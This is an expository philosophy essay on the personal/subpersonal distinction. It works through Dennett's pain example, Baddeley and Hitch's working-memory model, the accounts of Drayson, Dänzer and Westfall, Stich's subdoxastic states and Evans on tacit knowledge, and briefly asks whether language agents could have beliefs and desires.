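# Subpersonal processing and the beliefs and desires of whole agents

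## Describing a person and describing the person's parts

People usually explain what someone does by describing that person. They might say that she left early because she wanted to catch the last train and thought the roads would be slow. Psychologists and neuroscientists also explain behaviour by describing what goes on inside a person, for instance in the parts of the brain that process sound. Philosophers call explanations about the person "personal-level" and explanations about the parts "subpersonal-level". How the two fit together is one of the main problems in the philosophy of psychology.

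Daniel Dennett introduced the terms "personal" and "sub-personal" in his 1969 book *Content and Consciousness*, using pain as his example. When someone touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away, she does it because it hurts. The pain is in her fingers, which is why she moves her hand rather than her foot. There is very little more to say about *her*, since she does nothing in order to feel the pain and has no method for working out where it is. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-personal*, reads Dennett as holding that explanations about the person end here, sooner than many philosophers have supposed.

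Anyone who wants to know more has to switch from describing the woman to describing her nerves. Nerves in the skin carry signals to the spinal cord and brain, and other nerves carry signals out to the muscles. A physiologist can follow this path in as much detail as the instruments allow, but only the woman is in pain, not anything along the path. The conference abstract *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* (2026) quotes Dennett's remark from the book that in moving to the nerves "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well".

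In his foreword to Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), Dennett described how he came to distinguish personal and subpersonal levels of explanation. As a graduate student in Oxford in the 1960s, he attended a discussion of what to say about a person who tries to raise an arm that has gone numb from being lain on. The other students stared at him when he suggested that something in the brain must somehow amount to the trying, and that it might help to find out what science knew about it. His supervisor, Gilbert Ryle, had long argued that philosophers go wrong when they answer questions about people by describing hidden machinery inside them. Dennett was spending his days in the science library reading about that machinery, and he says the distinction grew out of his attempts to see what Ryle was doing and how he could get away with it. The distinction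 let him accept that explanations in terms of the person end at some point without reference to the brain, and still go on reading about neurons. Philosophers still dispute whether it applies to explanations, descriptions or the states themselves.

### Beliefs, desires and the actions they explain

Most explanations of what people do on purpose mention what they think and what they want. A woman at a bus stop lets two buses go by and gets on the third because she wants to get to Westminster and believes that the third bus goes there. She would have let that bus go by too if she had not wanted to go to Westminster, or if she had thought the bus went to Hackney. Together, the belief and the desire explain her action by showing why getting on made sense from her point of view. They do so even if she has misread the sign and the bus is actually going to Hackney.

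A belief is a state of taking something to be so, and a desire is a state of wanting something to be so. They differ when they do not match the facts. If someone believes that the bus goes to Westminster and it does not, her belief is mistaken, and she should drop it once she finds out. If she wants to be in Westminster and is not there yet, her desire is not mistaken, and she will try to get there.

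Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a content that a "that" clause can express. Zoe Drayson's 2024 entry in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives as examples the belief that the clock is slow and the hope that the meeting starts on time. A person can take different attitudes to the same content, such as believing, hoping, fearing or doubting that the meeting will start on time. Descriptions of desires in ordinary English tend to omit the "that" clause. For example, "She wants a coffee" means roughly that she wants it to be the case that she has a coffee.

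Pain does not fit this pattern so easily. Someone with a burnt finger may well believe that her finger is burnt, but the throbbing is not that belief, and it is hard to find a "that" clause for it. The personal level therefore includes more than beliefs and desires. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction* (2014), makes this point against philosophers who restrict the personal level to explanations that give a person's reasons, noting that Dennett's own opening example was not of that kind.

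### An explanation in terms of parts

A scientist can describe the nerves in the stove case without using any psychological words. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists began to offer explanations that were also about a person's parts but kept much of the vocabulary of psychology. They modelled the brain as storing, retrieving and transforming information, much as a computer does, and assigned different tasks to different components.

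A well-known case is the model of working memory that the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974. Working memory is the capacity to hold something in mind for a short time while making use of it, as people do when they add up a bill in their heads or follow spoken directions. In Drayson's summary for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, the model divides the capacity among three components:

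- the phonological loop, which stores speech-like sounds and rehearses them;
- the visuo-spatial sketchpad, which processes visual information and information about movement through space;
- the central executive, which coordinates the other two and separates relevant information from irrelevant.

Suppose a passer-by remarks on the weather and tells a driver to take the next left and then turn right at the church. On this model, the phonological loop keeps the sound of the words available by repeating them, and the sketchpad holds the layout of the two turns. The central executive coordinates these processes and screens out the remark about the weather. The two lower components divide again, the loop into an acoustic store and an articulatory process that does the rehearsing, and the sketchpad into a visual cache and what psychologists call an inner scribe.

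Psychologists borrowed this method, called functional analysis, from the study of complicated systems in general, including engines and digestive tracts. Drayson (2012) describes the steps in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*. The investigator picks a capacity of the whole system, breaks it into simpler capacities that would together produce it, assigns each of these to a component, and then analyzes the components in the same way. The analysis ends when the remaining tasks are simple enough for ordinary mechanical or biological laws to explain.

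The driver, not any of the components, remembers the way to the church. The phonological loop would treat nonsense syllables the same way it treats directions, and nothing in its operation has to do with churches or with wanting to arrive. The words "store" and "rehearse" come from descriptions of people, but a psychologist who applies them to the loop is describing a part, whether or not they are literally true of it. The job the loop does in the system makes it the phonological loop, so it doesn't have to be a single piece of tissue, and several scattered areas of the brain might do that job together.

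### Why "subpersonal" does not mean "unconscious"

The subpersonal level is different from Sigmund Freud's unconscious, though readers may confuse the two. When Freud said that a patient unconsciously resented her brother, he ascribed the resentment to her, not to a subsystem of her brain. It shaped how she treated her brother, and in principle she might come to admit to it. Drayson notes that the beliefs and desires Freud and others introduced still belonged to the person, even though people could not find them in themselves by introspection.

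People have never thought about much of what they believe. Nearly everyone believes that oranges are not green, and would leave the oranges behind when picking the green fruit out of a bowl, but few have ever said so to themselves. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", usually without being able to state a rule for ordering adjectives. Drayson uses both cases to argue that conscious awareness is a poor test of what belongs to the person. She thinks the more promising test is whether a state or capacity plays the right sort of role in the person's behaviour, though this leaves open how much integration is required and whether reflexes count as the relevant kind of behaviour.

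Dennett points out in his essay "Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness" that some stages of the visual system must use information about changes in the inner ear and about the small jumps of the eyes. The person herself has no access to that information. She cannot report it, and it would be strange to say that she *believes* anything about her inner ear merely because her visual system adjusts for changes in it. The philosopher Stephen Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to internal states of this kind, which carry information and help to cause beliefs but are not themselves beliefs.

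### Functional role

A state's functional role is its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other states, whatever the state consists of. For example, seeing drops on the window typically causes the belief that it is raining, and so does seeing a colleague arrive in a wet coat. In someone who wants to stay dry, the belief leads to picking up an umbrella. In someone who also believes that the washing is on the line, it leads to the belief that the washing is getting wet, and probably to a run into the garden. No single behaviour goes with the belief, because a person who enjoys the rain will leave the umbrella at home. A description of the role therefore has to mention other beliefs and desires, and describing the roles of most of those requires mentioning still others.

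A description of a role also leaves open what fills it. A fuel pump may be mechanical or electrical, provided that it gets fuel from the tank to the engine. J. A. Deutsch, one of the psychologists who brought functional analysis into the study of the mind, took the same view of behaviour in 1960. In a passage that Drayson quotes, he wrote that a machine's behaviour as a whole depends on how its parts are related to one another, and that their precise properties do not matter. Deutsch's claim was about how to explain behaviour. The claim that a belief *is* whatever state has the right role goes further, and many philosophers reject it.

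### Language models and language agents

If what matters about a part is its role, then a part might be made of almost anything, so it is natural to ask about computers. Most of this attention now goes to language models, which are programs that calculate with a very large set of numbers called weights, numbering in the billions in many current systems. Developers set the weights by training, in which the program predicts each next piece of an enormous quantity of text and the weights are adjusted slightly to improve the predictions. Later rounds of training favour outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. When someone types in a question, the program turns the text into numbers and puts them through many layers of calculation with the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ from one text to the next. The last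 layer gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, building up an answer token by token.

A language model on its own only produces text. A language agent adds software that connects the model to memory, planning and tools so that it can pursue a task. The memory may be just a file of notes that the software shows the model when needed, and the tools might include a web browser or a way to run code. When the model's output contains a command, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the system finishes the task or stops without finishing it. Suppose someone asks such an agent for the cheapest train to Leeds, and it searches one timetable site, then a second, then corrects its notes. It is natural to say that the agent tried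 the second site because it wanted the lowest fare and believed the first site was out of date. It is also possible to describe everything that happened in terms of weights, activations, stored notes and commands, without mentioning beliefs.

### The question about wholes and parts

Few people would say that a phonological loop believes anything about churches, and even fewer would say so of a nerve cell or a single weight in a model. But the driver, who has beliefs and desires, is made of parts like loops and nerve cells. Can states that are not beliefs or desires together give a whole agent genuine ones? If so, what must those states do, and does it matter that the driver's parts are biological?

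According to Drayson's encyclopedia entry, some philosophers use "person" to mean a rational and reflective being who can answer for her actions. In that sense, infants, other animals and machines have no personal level. Most cognitive scientists use the word more loosely, for any individual cognitive system, and would credit a rat with a personality or an artificial system with competence in a language. The looser usage has the advantage of leaving open whether machines have a personal level. Because "person" is ambiguous, "whole agent" is a safer term for the person, animal or artificial system to which we ascribe beliefs, desires and actions, as opposed to its parts.

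Dennett's 1969 book contains the beginnings of two different answers. As the stove example shows, he thought that an account of the nerves is no longer about pain. He took a different view of acting for a reason, which *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* sets beside the passage on pain. In the book, he wrote that what makes something a person's real reason is that an event with that content is among the information-processing events that cause her action. The woman at the bus stop may have wanted both to get to Westminster and to get out of the rain, and either desire would make sense of her getting on the bus. On this view, which desire she acted on would depend on what took place inside her. The same would presumably hold for the agent with the timetables, and an observer who had seen only its searches and notes could not yet say whether it had reasons of its own. If the right causes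 and effects among the parts are enough for a belief, there is no obvious reason why they could not occur in silicon. But if living tissue contributes something that no arrangement of causes and effects can supply, a machine might behave exactly as the driver does and still believe nothing about the church.

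## What the personal/subpersonal distinction divides

Philosophers do not agree on what the words "personal" and "subpersonal" apply to. Drayson found writers applying them to explanations, states, events, processes, mechanisms and facts, and she quotes several who find the distinction obscure. The disagreement matters for beliefs because, if the distinction sorts states into two kinds, it may seem to follow at once that nothing subpersonal could be a belief, whereas nothing follows about what a belief is if it only sorts explanations.

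Suppose that Maya wants to water an apple tree at the end of her garden. She looks at the tree, judges that it is about ten metres away, and fetches the long hose instead of the short one. Her visual system has been at work too. Her eyes sit a few centimetres apart and so receive slightly different images of the tree, and parts of her brain use the difference, among other cues, to estimate depth. Each way of drawing the distinction divides up the case differently:

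| What the distinction divides | Personal | Subpersonal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Maya fetched the long hose because she judged the tree to be ten metres away and wanted to water it. | Maya can judge distances because parts of her visual system compare the two images and combine the result with other cues. |
| Descriptive statements | "Maya thinks the tree is ten metres away." | "Maya's visual system compares the images from her two eyes." |
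| States | Maya's belief that the tree is ten metres away | The state of her visual system that registers the difference between the images |
| Facts | The fact that Maya has judged the distance | The fact that certain cells in her brain are active |

The rows look so alike that it is easy to slide from one to another.

### Earlier events and working parts

Drayson argued in 2012 that the distinction is primarily between two kinds of psychological explanation, horizontal and vertical. A horizontal explanation accounts for a particular event by citing earlier events, as when someone says that a window broke because a boy threw a stone at it. A vertical explanation accounts for what a thing is like, or what it can do, by citing its parts, as when someone says that glass shatters as it does because of its molecular structure. The names come from the habit of drawing time from left to right and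 placing parts beneath the wholes they compose.

On this account, everyday explanations of action are horizontal. For example, Maya fetched the long hose because of her judgement about the distance and her wish to water the tree. A psychologist who asks how Maya can judge distances at all wants a vertical explanation, which functional analysis provides. The same method was used to develop the model of working memory.

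Drayson thinks the two labels prevent confusion, because psychologists use the same words in both kinds of explanation. They may say that Maya judged the distance and also that her visual system judged it. Followers of Wittgenstein have objected that only whole people and animals can judge anything, so it is a mistake to say that a brain area does. According to Drayson, Dennett introduced the term "subpersonal" to defend the psychologists. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, thinks this history is wrong. In 1969 Dennett accepted that events in the nervous system had content, but he rejected talk of brain parts that believe or infer, and endorsed it only in later work.

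Drayson argues that the existence of two kinds of explanation does not by itself show that there are two kinds of state. An explanation can be useful even if not every term in it names something inside a person. The philosopher Helen Steward, for instance, denies that talk of beliefs usually commits anyone to unobservable items in the head. On a view like hers, Maya believes that the tree is ten metres away because she stands in a certain relation to a proposition. Psychological descriptions of a person's parts can also commit us to less than they seem to. John Bickle treats them as guides to where in the brain to search, which scientists can discard once they have found the neural mechanism.

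Suppose instead that both explanations refer to inner states. Jerry Fodor held that to have a belief is to stand in a computational relation to an internal representation, an inner symbol that carries the belief's content. If he was right, "Maya's belief about the tree" and some phrase in a computational theory of Maya's brain refer to the same state. Drayson concludes that on this common view there are two kinds of explanation, but no corresponding division between personal and subpersonal states.

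The horizontal/vertical contrast has some clear counterexamples. Light from the tree strikes Maya's retinas, signals pass to her brain, and a comparison of the two images yields an estimate of depth. This explanation is horizontal, since it goes from one event to the next, but it mentions only parts of Maya. Westfall's *Constructing Persons* gives the case of Brent, who took a pill at a concert and explains his later foul mood by what the drug did to his serotonin. Brent cites earlier causes, but few people would call them personal.

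But some personal explanations do not look horizontal. In Dänzer's example, Paul can pick out flying mammals because he knows what bats look like and that they are the only flying mammals. His knowledge need not come before his ability the way the stone comes before the broken glass. Westfall adds that we might explain why John is a good philosopher by saying that he listens carefully, thinks of clever objections and keeps the bigger picture in view. This explanation breaks a capacity into simpler ones, as a vertical explanation should, but the simpler capacities are all John's own. Drayson's contrast therefore describes typical cases but does not work as a definition. Her argument about states is unaffected, because it does not depend on whether an explanation is horizontal or vertical.

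### What others have added

In her 2014 survey, Drayson says that philosophers have often supplemented the distinction with metaphysical claims about what mental states are. William Lycan, for example, identifies each kind of mental state with a condition of one or more of a person's subsystems. Fodor made a similar claim about computational states, but left open whether a belief is identical with such a state or only supervenes on it, so that the belief could not differ unless something computational did too. He later admitted that his work may have encouraged people to confuse functional analysis, a method in psychology, with a theory of mental states. The method is just as compatible with other theories. For example, someone who thinks that each kind of belief is a kind of brain state can use it to find out which kind.

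Jennifer Hornsby and John McDowell, by contrast, claim that explanations in terms of reasons are subject to standards of rationality and that accounts of mechanisms cannot replace them. Drayson thinks they use Dennett's terms for a different distinction, the one Wilfrid Sellars drew between the "space of reasons" and the "space of causes".

*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* argues, against Drayson, that everyone in this dispute can share one neutral distinction and disagree about how its two sides relate. Part of the evidence is Dennett's 1969 proposal to replace the word "aware" with two terms, both of which apply to whole people. One term requires that a language module inside the person make the experience available for report, and the other does not. If Maya steps round a tree while deep in a phone call, she might be aware of it in only one of these senses, and only facts about her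 parts would settle which. Dennett was revising a personal-level word to fit subpersonal processing, although in the same book he had kept pain separate from that processing. This makes it hard to read into his distinction any single view of how the two sides relate.

### What a statement is transparently about

Dänzer looks for a definition of the personal/subpersonal distinction that Fodor and Hornsby could both accept. If the definition included the claim that beliefs cannot be states of the brain, Fodor would reject it, and the two would have no common way to state their disagreement. Dänzer calls a definition without such claims "thin". He applies the distinction first to statements and then to explanations. An explanation joins statements with a "because", so we can sort explanations by the statements they contain.

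Grammar is a poor guide to whether a statement is personal or subpersonal. "Maya is in such-and-such a neural state" has Maya as its subject, but it plainly belongs with descriptions of her brain. It seems better to go by what a statement is about. But functionalists hold that mental states are whatever plays certain roles, and some of them think that "Maya believes the tree is ten metres away" means the same as "Maya has an internal state with that content which plays the role of a belief". If they are right, each sentence is about both her mind and her internal organization, and every report of a belief belongs on both levels.

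Dänzer's way out is that even if these functionalists are right, they are not *obviously* right. His definition has three parts:

- A statement is transparently about something if this is obvious to anyone who fully understands the statement and has the concept of that thing.
- A statement is personal if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions. "Events" here includes states such as belief.
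- A statement is subpersonal if it is transparently about a person's parts or internal organization.

"Maya thinks the tree is ten metres away" counts as personal only, because anyone who understands it must see that it is about what she thinks, while many people understand it and deny that it is about her internal parts. "Maya's visual system compares the images from her two eyes" counts as subpersonal only. Some statements are partly personal and partly subpersonal, such as "Maya's belief about the tree consists in her brain's holding a certain representation". Explanations can also be mixed. Drayson's standard case uses a statement about how the visual system works to explain why Maya can judge distances.

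One could object that the definition is too broad. "Maya has a torn muscle in her right calf" is transparently about one of her parts, so it counts as subpersonal, though it seems to have nothing to do with her mind. Dänzer accepts this result. To exclude calf muscles, he would have to say which parts matter to having a mind, and a single neuron is arguably about as dispensable as the muscle. Some theorists also think that the whole body contributes to cognition, and they would dispute any boundary he proposed. His reply is reasonable for a definition that is meant to be neutral, but it means that calling a process subpersonal does not imply that it has anything to do with psychology.

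Another objection is that some beliefs may not be mental states. Maya still believes that the tree is ten metres away while she is indoors making tea and thinking of something else. Galen Strawson has argued that all mental states are conscious. If he is right, this dormant belief is not a mental state, and a report of it is not obviously about her mind. Dänzer replies that he can simply stipulate that "mental" covers the examples introductory textbooks usually list, including belief, and anything sufficiently like them. This definition puts the report of Maya's belief on the personal side, but it neither shows nor is meant to show that Strawson is wrong about the mind.

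### States and facts

Westfall thinks that the distinction applies first to states, and that an explanation is personal if it cites personal states. He agrees with Drayson that Maya's belief might turn out to be a computational state of her brain, but denies that the distinction between states would then disappear. Even if every personal state is also subpersonal, many subpersonal states will not be personal. For instance, vision scientists say that the visual system "assumes" that light comes from overhead, which helps it determine whether a shaded patch on the trunk is a bump or a hollow. Maya may believe the same thing about light, but the assumption in her visual system is not that belief, and in some illusions it determines how things look to her despite what she believes.

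A theory of this kind has to explain what personal states have in common. People have moods, skills, pains and character traits as well as beliefs, and Westfall doubts that any one functional role covers them all. He proposes that a state is personal if it belongs to a kind that people use in their everyday understanding of one another. He compares this with money. What makes something money depends partly on how people think and act, whereas the chemical structure of water does not. He accepts that the boundary can move, so implicit biases may become personal states if enough people start explaining each other's behaviour by them. His proposal explains why we count belief as personal, but not what has to go on inside Maya for her to have a belief.

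On the remaining reading, the distinction divides facts. Hornsby finds in Ryle and Wittgenstein the idea of "personal-level facts", which digging deeper cannot illuminate any further. Maya's having judged the distance would be one of these, separate from the activity of her brain cells. How much this reading adds depends on what a fact is. If a fact is just what a true statement states, sorting facts is little different from sorting statements. If it is a piece of the world that several statements can describe, a defender of this reading has to show that the statements about Maya and about her cells do not describe the same piece.

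### Whether subpersonal states can make up a belief

A follower of Fodor and a follower of Hornsby could agree about whether each explanation and statement in Maya's case is personal or subpersonal, but they would still disagree about whether her belief is a state of her brain. Even someone who thinks there are no beliefs could accept Dänzer's sorting, since a statement can be about Pegasus even though Pegasus does not exist.

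If the distinction divides mental states, whether a belief can be subpersonal depends on how one uses the word. Some philosophers use "subpersonal" for every state mentioned in a theory of a person's parts, and a few of these states may well be beliefs. Others use it only for states that are not beliefs or other everyday mental states, which Stich called subdoxastic. Drayson points out that José Bermúdez moves between the two uses. Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory as one about subpersonal architecture, adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious reasoning, and concludes that the theory cannot explain how people evaluate their own thinking. His description of Fodor's theory is true only in the broad sense of "subpersonal", and his claim about conscious reasoning only in the narrow sense, so his conclusion does not follow.

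Even in the narrow sense, "no subpersonal state is a belief" is true in much the way that "no brick is a house" is true. It leaves open whether many such states, suitably related, could together make it the case that Maya believes something. A philosopher can rule this out by defining personal-level facts as those that no facts about parts could explain, but she then needs a separate argument that Maya's judgement is such a fact.

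### Animals and infants

A cat on Maya's fence looks at the nearest branch of the apple tree, crouches and jumps. It seems to want to get into the tree and to have judged the distance to the branch. Scientists could study how its visual system estimates depth, as they could with Maya's. Yet many philosophers would deny that the cat is a person.

Harry Frankfurt's account of persons is a well-known example. As *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021) explains it, a person cares about which of her desires move her to act. She may want a cigarette, for instance, but also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt calls creatures that don't care which of their desires move them "wantons", and he counts all non-human animals, all infants and some human adults among them. He does not deny that wantons have desires. A cat can want to be in a tree, and that desire can move it to jump.

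This makes trouble for any definition that relies on the word "person". If we read "person" in Dänzer's definition in Frankfurt's sense, "The cat wants to get into the tree" is neither personal nor subpersonal, because it is not about a person or a person's parts. Dänzer allows that some statements fall outside the distinction, but it would be odd to leave this one out when the contrast between the cat and its visual system is so like the contrast between Maya and hers. The result is odder still for infants. A hungry baby wants milk long before she can have any view about her own desires. Once she can have one, she becomes a person in Frankfurt's sense, and reports of her wanting milk would become personal even if nothing about the wanting had changed.

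Hornsby accepts that biology may need a separate distinction between an animal and its parts. She thinks it would serve a different purpose from the personal/subpersonal one, as long as we do not explain what animals do by their needs, desires, intentions and beliefs. That condition is hard to meet with the cat, since the natural explanation of its jump mentions what it wanted and how far away it thought the branch was.

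de Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007), in *Beyond persons*, treat the reference to persons in the two terms as an accident. They use "personal" for agents in general and "subpersonal" for the machinery inside them, and they extend the distinction to artificial agents as well as animals. Their reason has nothing to do with rationality or self-reflection. Countless features of the garden affect the cat's nervous system, and a scientist who wants to explain the jump has to know which of them matter. The branch matters because it is what the cat is jumping to, and that is a description of the cat, not of its neurons. Their argument shows that even a study of the machinery needs a description of the whole animal. It does not show that the description has to include beliefs, since a biologist might say that a moth flies towards a lamp without supposing that the moth believes anything about lamps.

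## What separates a belief from other information in an agent

A moth's nervous system carries information about the lamp it flies towards, and Maya's visual system carries information about the small differences between the images in her two eyes. Neither piece of information seems to be a belief, whereas Maya plainly believes that the apple tree is ten metres away. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) tried to explain this distinction, which people draw readily in everyday life, and to persuade psychologists, who mostly ignored it, that it mattered to their science too.

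Stich began with beliefs that people do not infer from other beliefs. Someone who sees a pig a few metres away, for example, simply comes to believe that there is a pig nearby. The states that carry information from her eyes to that belief are subdoxastic. In one of Stich's examples, people who have heard a few grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can sort new ones with impressive consistency, but cannot say how they do it. Presumably some mechanism in them stores information about the grammar of their language.

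Another example comes from the psychologist Béla Julesz's experiments on depth perception. He showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, the pattern looked flat. When he moved a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest. The dots were random, so nothing in either pattern alone suggested depth, and the viewers could not explain why some dots looked nearer. In the last example, E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not point to any difference.

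### Access and integration

Stich thinks that two features of beliefs explain why we don't count these states as beliefs. One is that beliefs are accessible to consciousness. A normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say that it is so when asked, and she can also say whether she believes it. (Toddlers can often do the first but not the second.) Even if she is temporarily paralysed or wants to mislead the questioner, the thought will usually come to mind.

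The other feature is inferential integration. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Integration depends on how many inferences a belief *could* contribute to. People do not draw every inference open to them, and some they do draw are bad.

The grammar case shows how much a stored rule lacks. Suppose that Tom's brain stores the rule behind "old purple house", that words for age come before words for colour, and uses it whenever he speaks or listens. (Stich doubted that speakers store grammar in this form, but assumed it for the sake of argument.) Tom has never thought about the rule. One day he opens a textbook that says English adjectives can go in any order, and he accepts that if English puts age words before colour words, the textbook is wrong. The inference open to him is short:

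1. English puts age words before colour words.
2. If English puts age words before colour words, the textbook is wrong.
3. So the textbook is wrong.

A linguist who believed both premises would probably draw the conclusion immediately. Tom believes only the second. His brain contains the information in the first, but it does not combine with his belief about the textbook, so he reads on without drawing the conclusion. In Stich's own version, someone has a grammatical rule stored and believes that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken, but she does not conclude that he is.

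Tom could still work out the rule by saying a few phrases to himself and noticing that "purple old house" sounds wrong. But then he would have formed a new belief by listening to himself, as linguists do. Stich remarks that writing a grammar would be far less work if people had direct access to the rules.

The stored rule is also largely isolated from what Tom learns. The linguist might have picked up her belief from a colleague, a book or recordings, and she might give it up after reading another book. If a lecturer wrongly convinced Tom that colour words come first, he would probably still say "old purple house". The rule does help to produce his beliefs about what people have said and which sentences sound right, so Stich claims only that its connections to his beliefs are few and specialised.

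Stich admits that the photographs are the case in which we are least confident that the state is not a belief. Some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, just as a woman thinking about something else can give her mother's maiden name if asked. Stich suggests that the question about the name brings up a belief she already had, while a question about the pupils would cause a man to form a new one. His evidence is the state's isolation. A man who had noticed that the earlobes were larger in the retouched photograph would be unlikely to conclude that several features were larger, unless he became aware of the pupils.

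Gilbert Harman argued for a much wider use of the word "belief". He held that people infer how far away things are from cues such as texture and overlap, and that this inference starts from the stimulation of the retina. Since he thought only beliefs can serve as premises, he concluded that there is reason to count the stimulations themselves as beliefs. Stich agrees that early visual processing may well turn out to resemble ordinary inference, but thinks that if so, we should give up the idea that only beliefs take part in inference. He denies that this is just a dispute about words, because if everyone adopted Harman's usage, psychologists would still need a new term for the states that people can report and use in all sorts of reasoning. Harman also had trouble saying what a perceiver believes when her retina is stimulated, and suggested that it might be impossible to put into words. Stich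 can describe the information in plain terms because he does not have to say that she believes it.

Drayson points out that Stich took beliefs to be states of one mental subsystem, whose contents are conscious and well connected. Philosophers who deny that beliefs are items in the head can still use these two marks. They can say that Maya can report what she believes and reason from it, but can do neither with the information in her visual system.

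### Which mark matters more

Stich ended his paper by asking why access and integration go together. He suspected it was no accident but had no explanation. Smithies (2019), in a post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that access is what makes a state a belief. He starts from the fact that beliefs are open to rational criticism. Someone can be criticized for holding two beliefs that contradict each other, but Tom can't be criticized in this way if he accepts the lecturer's claim while his brain stores a rule that conflicts with it. Smithies thinks beliefs are subject to rational standards because a believer is disposed to judge consciously, when she considers the matter, that things are as she believes. She keeps this disposition even in dreamless sleep.

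Smithies supports this with two variations on the Chomsky example. In the first, a woman is disposed to judge that the rule holds, and believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to infer that he is. Smithies says she is irrational because she is committed to the conclusion, so she must believe the rule even though it is isolated. In the second, she is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that the rule holds. Smithies says this is also irrational because she is not entitled to draw the conclusion, so she does not believe the rule even though it is integrated.

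His verdict on the woman who draws the conclusion is disputable. If integration were enough for belief, she would believe the rule, her inference would be fine, and her mistake would be failing to acknowledge something she believes. Calling the inference itself the mistake already gives priority to conscious judgement. Still, the example shows that someone who relies on integration alone has to accept beliefs that a person would not recognise as her own even on reflection.

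### Evans on thought and tacit knowledge

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, a condition on having thoughts at all. If someone can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G, she must also be able to think that *a* is G. Maya can think that the tree is tall and that her neighbour is rich, so she must be able to think that her neighbour is tall. It is less obvious that she must be able to think that the tree is rich. *The generality of particular thought* states the constraint for "some reasonable range" of subjects and properties, raises objections to two arguments for a strong version of it, and offers a new argument for a weaker one.

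Stich's marks concern what a person can do with information she already has, while the constraint concerns which thoughts she can have, whether or not she believes them. Maya can have the thought that her neighbour is tall while merely wondering whether it is true. The constraint also does not guarantee integration, since she could satisfy it while rarely putting two of her beliefs together. A visual system may have limited generality. If it can register that one dot has moved slightly and another has moved a lot, it can presumably register that the first has moved a lot. But it could not represent the dot as badly printed, or the neighbour as having moved house.

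Evans also distinguished beliefs from tacit knowledge, which many linguists and philosophers think speakers have of their own language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a speaker called Ruth who knows in the ordinary sense that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois, and will say so if asked. She also tacitly knows a theory of what English expressions mean, but she cannot think about its content or tell anyone what it is.

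Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's view using a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. If we casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, we add nothing to saying that the food made it ill and that it now avoids it. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can act on the belief in many other ways. She might keep the food away from her family, feed it to an enemy, swallow a little more each day to build up resistance, or eat just enough to get out of an obligation. What she does depends on her other beliefs and her desires. We would start to take talk of the rat's belief seriously if the rat kept its young away from the food, carried some to where a rival feeds, and put some in an experimenter's tea.

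By this test, what Tom's brain stores about English is even less like a belief than the rat's state is. Wright finds no desire that leads speakers to use their tacit knowledge of meaning to interpret sentences, and nothing else they would use it for if they wanted something different. Someone who knows the rules explicitly, by contrast, can lie about them or keep them to herself. Stich's idea of integration requires that a belief be able to combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. Evans's test adds that it must also be able to combine with different desires to produce different actions.

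Evans described tacit knowledge as a set of dispositions, each with an underlying state that causes the speaker to respond as she does. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred sentences. One speaker might have a hundred separate states, one for each sentence. Another might have twenty, one for each word, and use two of them whenever she understands a sentence. How people learn and forget the language could show which kind of speaker they are. Speakers with a state for each word should be able to understand new combinations of familiar words, and if illness or forgetfulness leaves them unable to understand one sentence, they should tend to lose others that share a word with it.

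Wright accepts that findings like these would be significant, but doubts that they would justify calling the states knowledge of what the words mean. A theorist could instead list the meanings of the hundred sentences and add that a single brain state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing a given name. Waights Hickman, in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, raises the opposite objection to Evans. She argues that speakers' knowledge of meaning is implicit, not tacit, and that they can draw on it in reasoning. If she is right, some knowledge of language is much closer to belief than Tom's rule about adjectives is.

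Evans's little language also shows how a whole can have an ability that none of its parts has. A speaker who has a state for each word and understands "*a* is F" and "*b* is G" can also understand "*a* is G", and so can think that *a* is G. The states for the words need not be beliefs, and none of them has to understand anything.

### Where the marks give unclear answers

Unconscious beliefs are a problem for the idea that beliefs must be accessible to consciousness. A woman might believe that her parents preferred her brother but sincerely deny it. The belief could be well integrated, leading her to expect a smaller inheritance and to read favouritism into a birthday card. Stich replies that people have access to their beliefs unless something blocks it, and that psychoanalysts claim to have found such a block. This reply would be too permissive if anyone could use it to count a grammatical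 rule as a blocked belief. Stich allows that evidence of a block might change our minds about grammar, but he would still resist beliefs that are by nature hidden from consciousness. The reply also assumes that the woman's unconscious state is much like a conscious belief. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, point out that many accounts of puzzling behaviour assume that unconscious states have something like the structure of conscious beliefs and desires.

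Many ordinary beliefs never get combined. Priya knows that her cousin is allergic to nuts and that the cake contains almonds, yet she offers him a slice. She can access both beliefs but has not integrated them. Stich can reply that integration concerns the inferences a person could draw, and Priya would surely take the plate back if someone said "nuts". Mandelbaum (2014) raises a harder problem, arguing that people generally believe what they hear, even when they know it is false, because they form beliefs before checking them against what they already believe. If so, a new belief can initially conflict with the rest. But it might still be available for inference and later correction, so the conflict would not show that it was isolated in Stich's sense.

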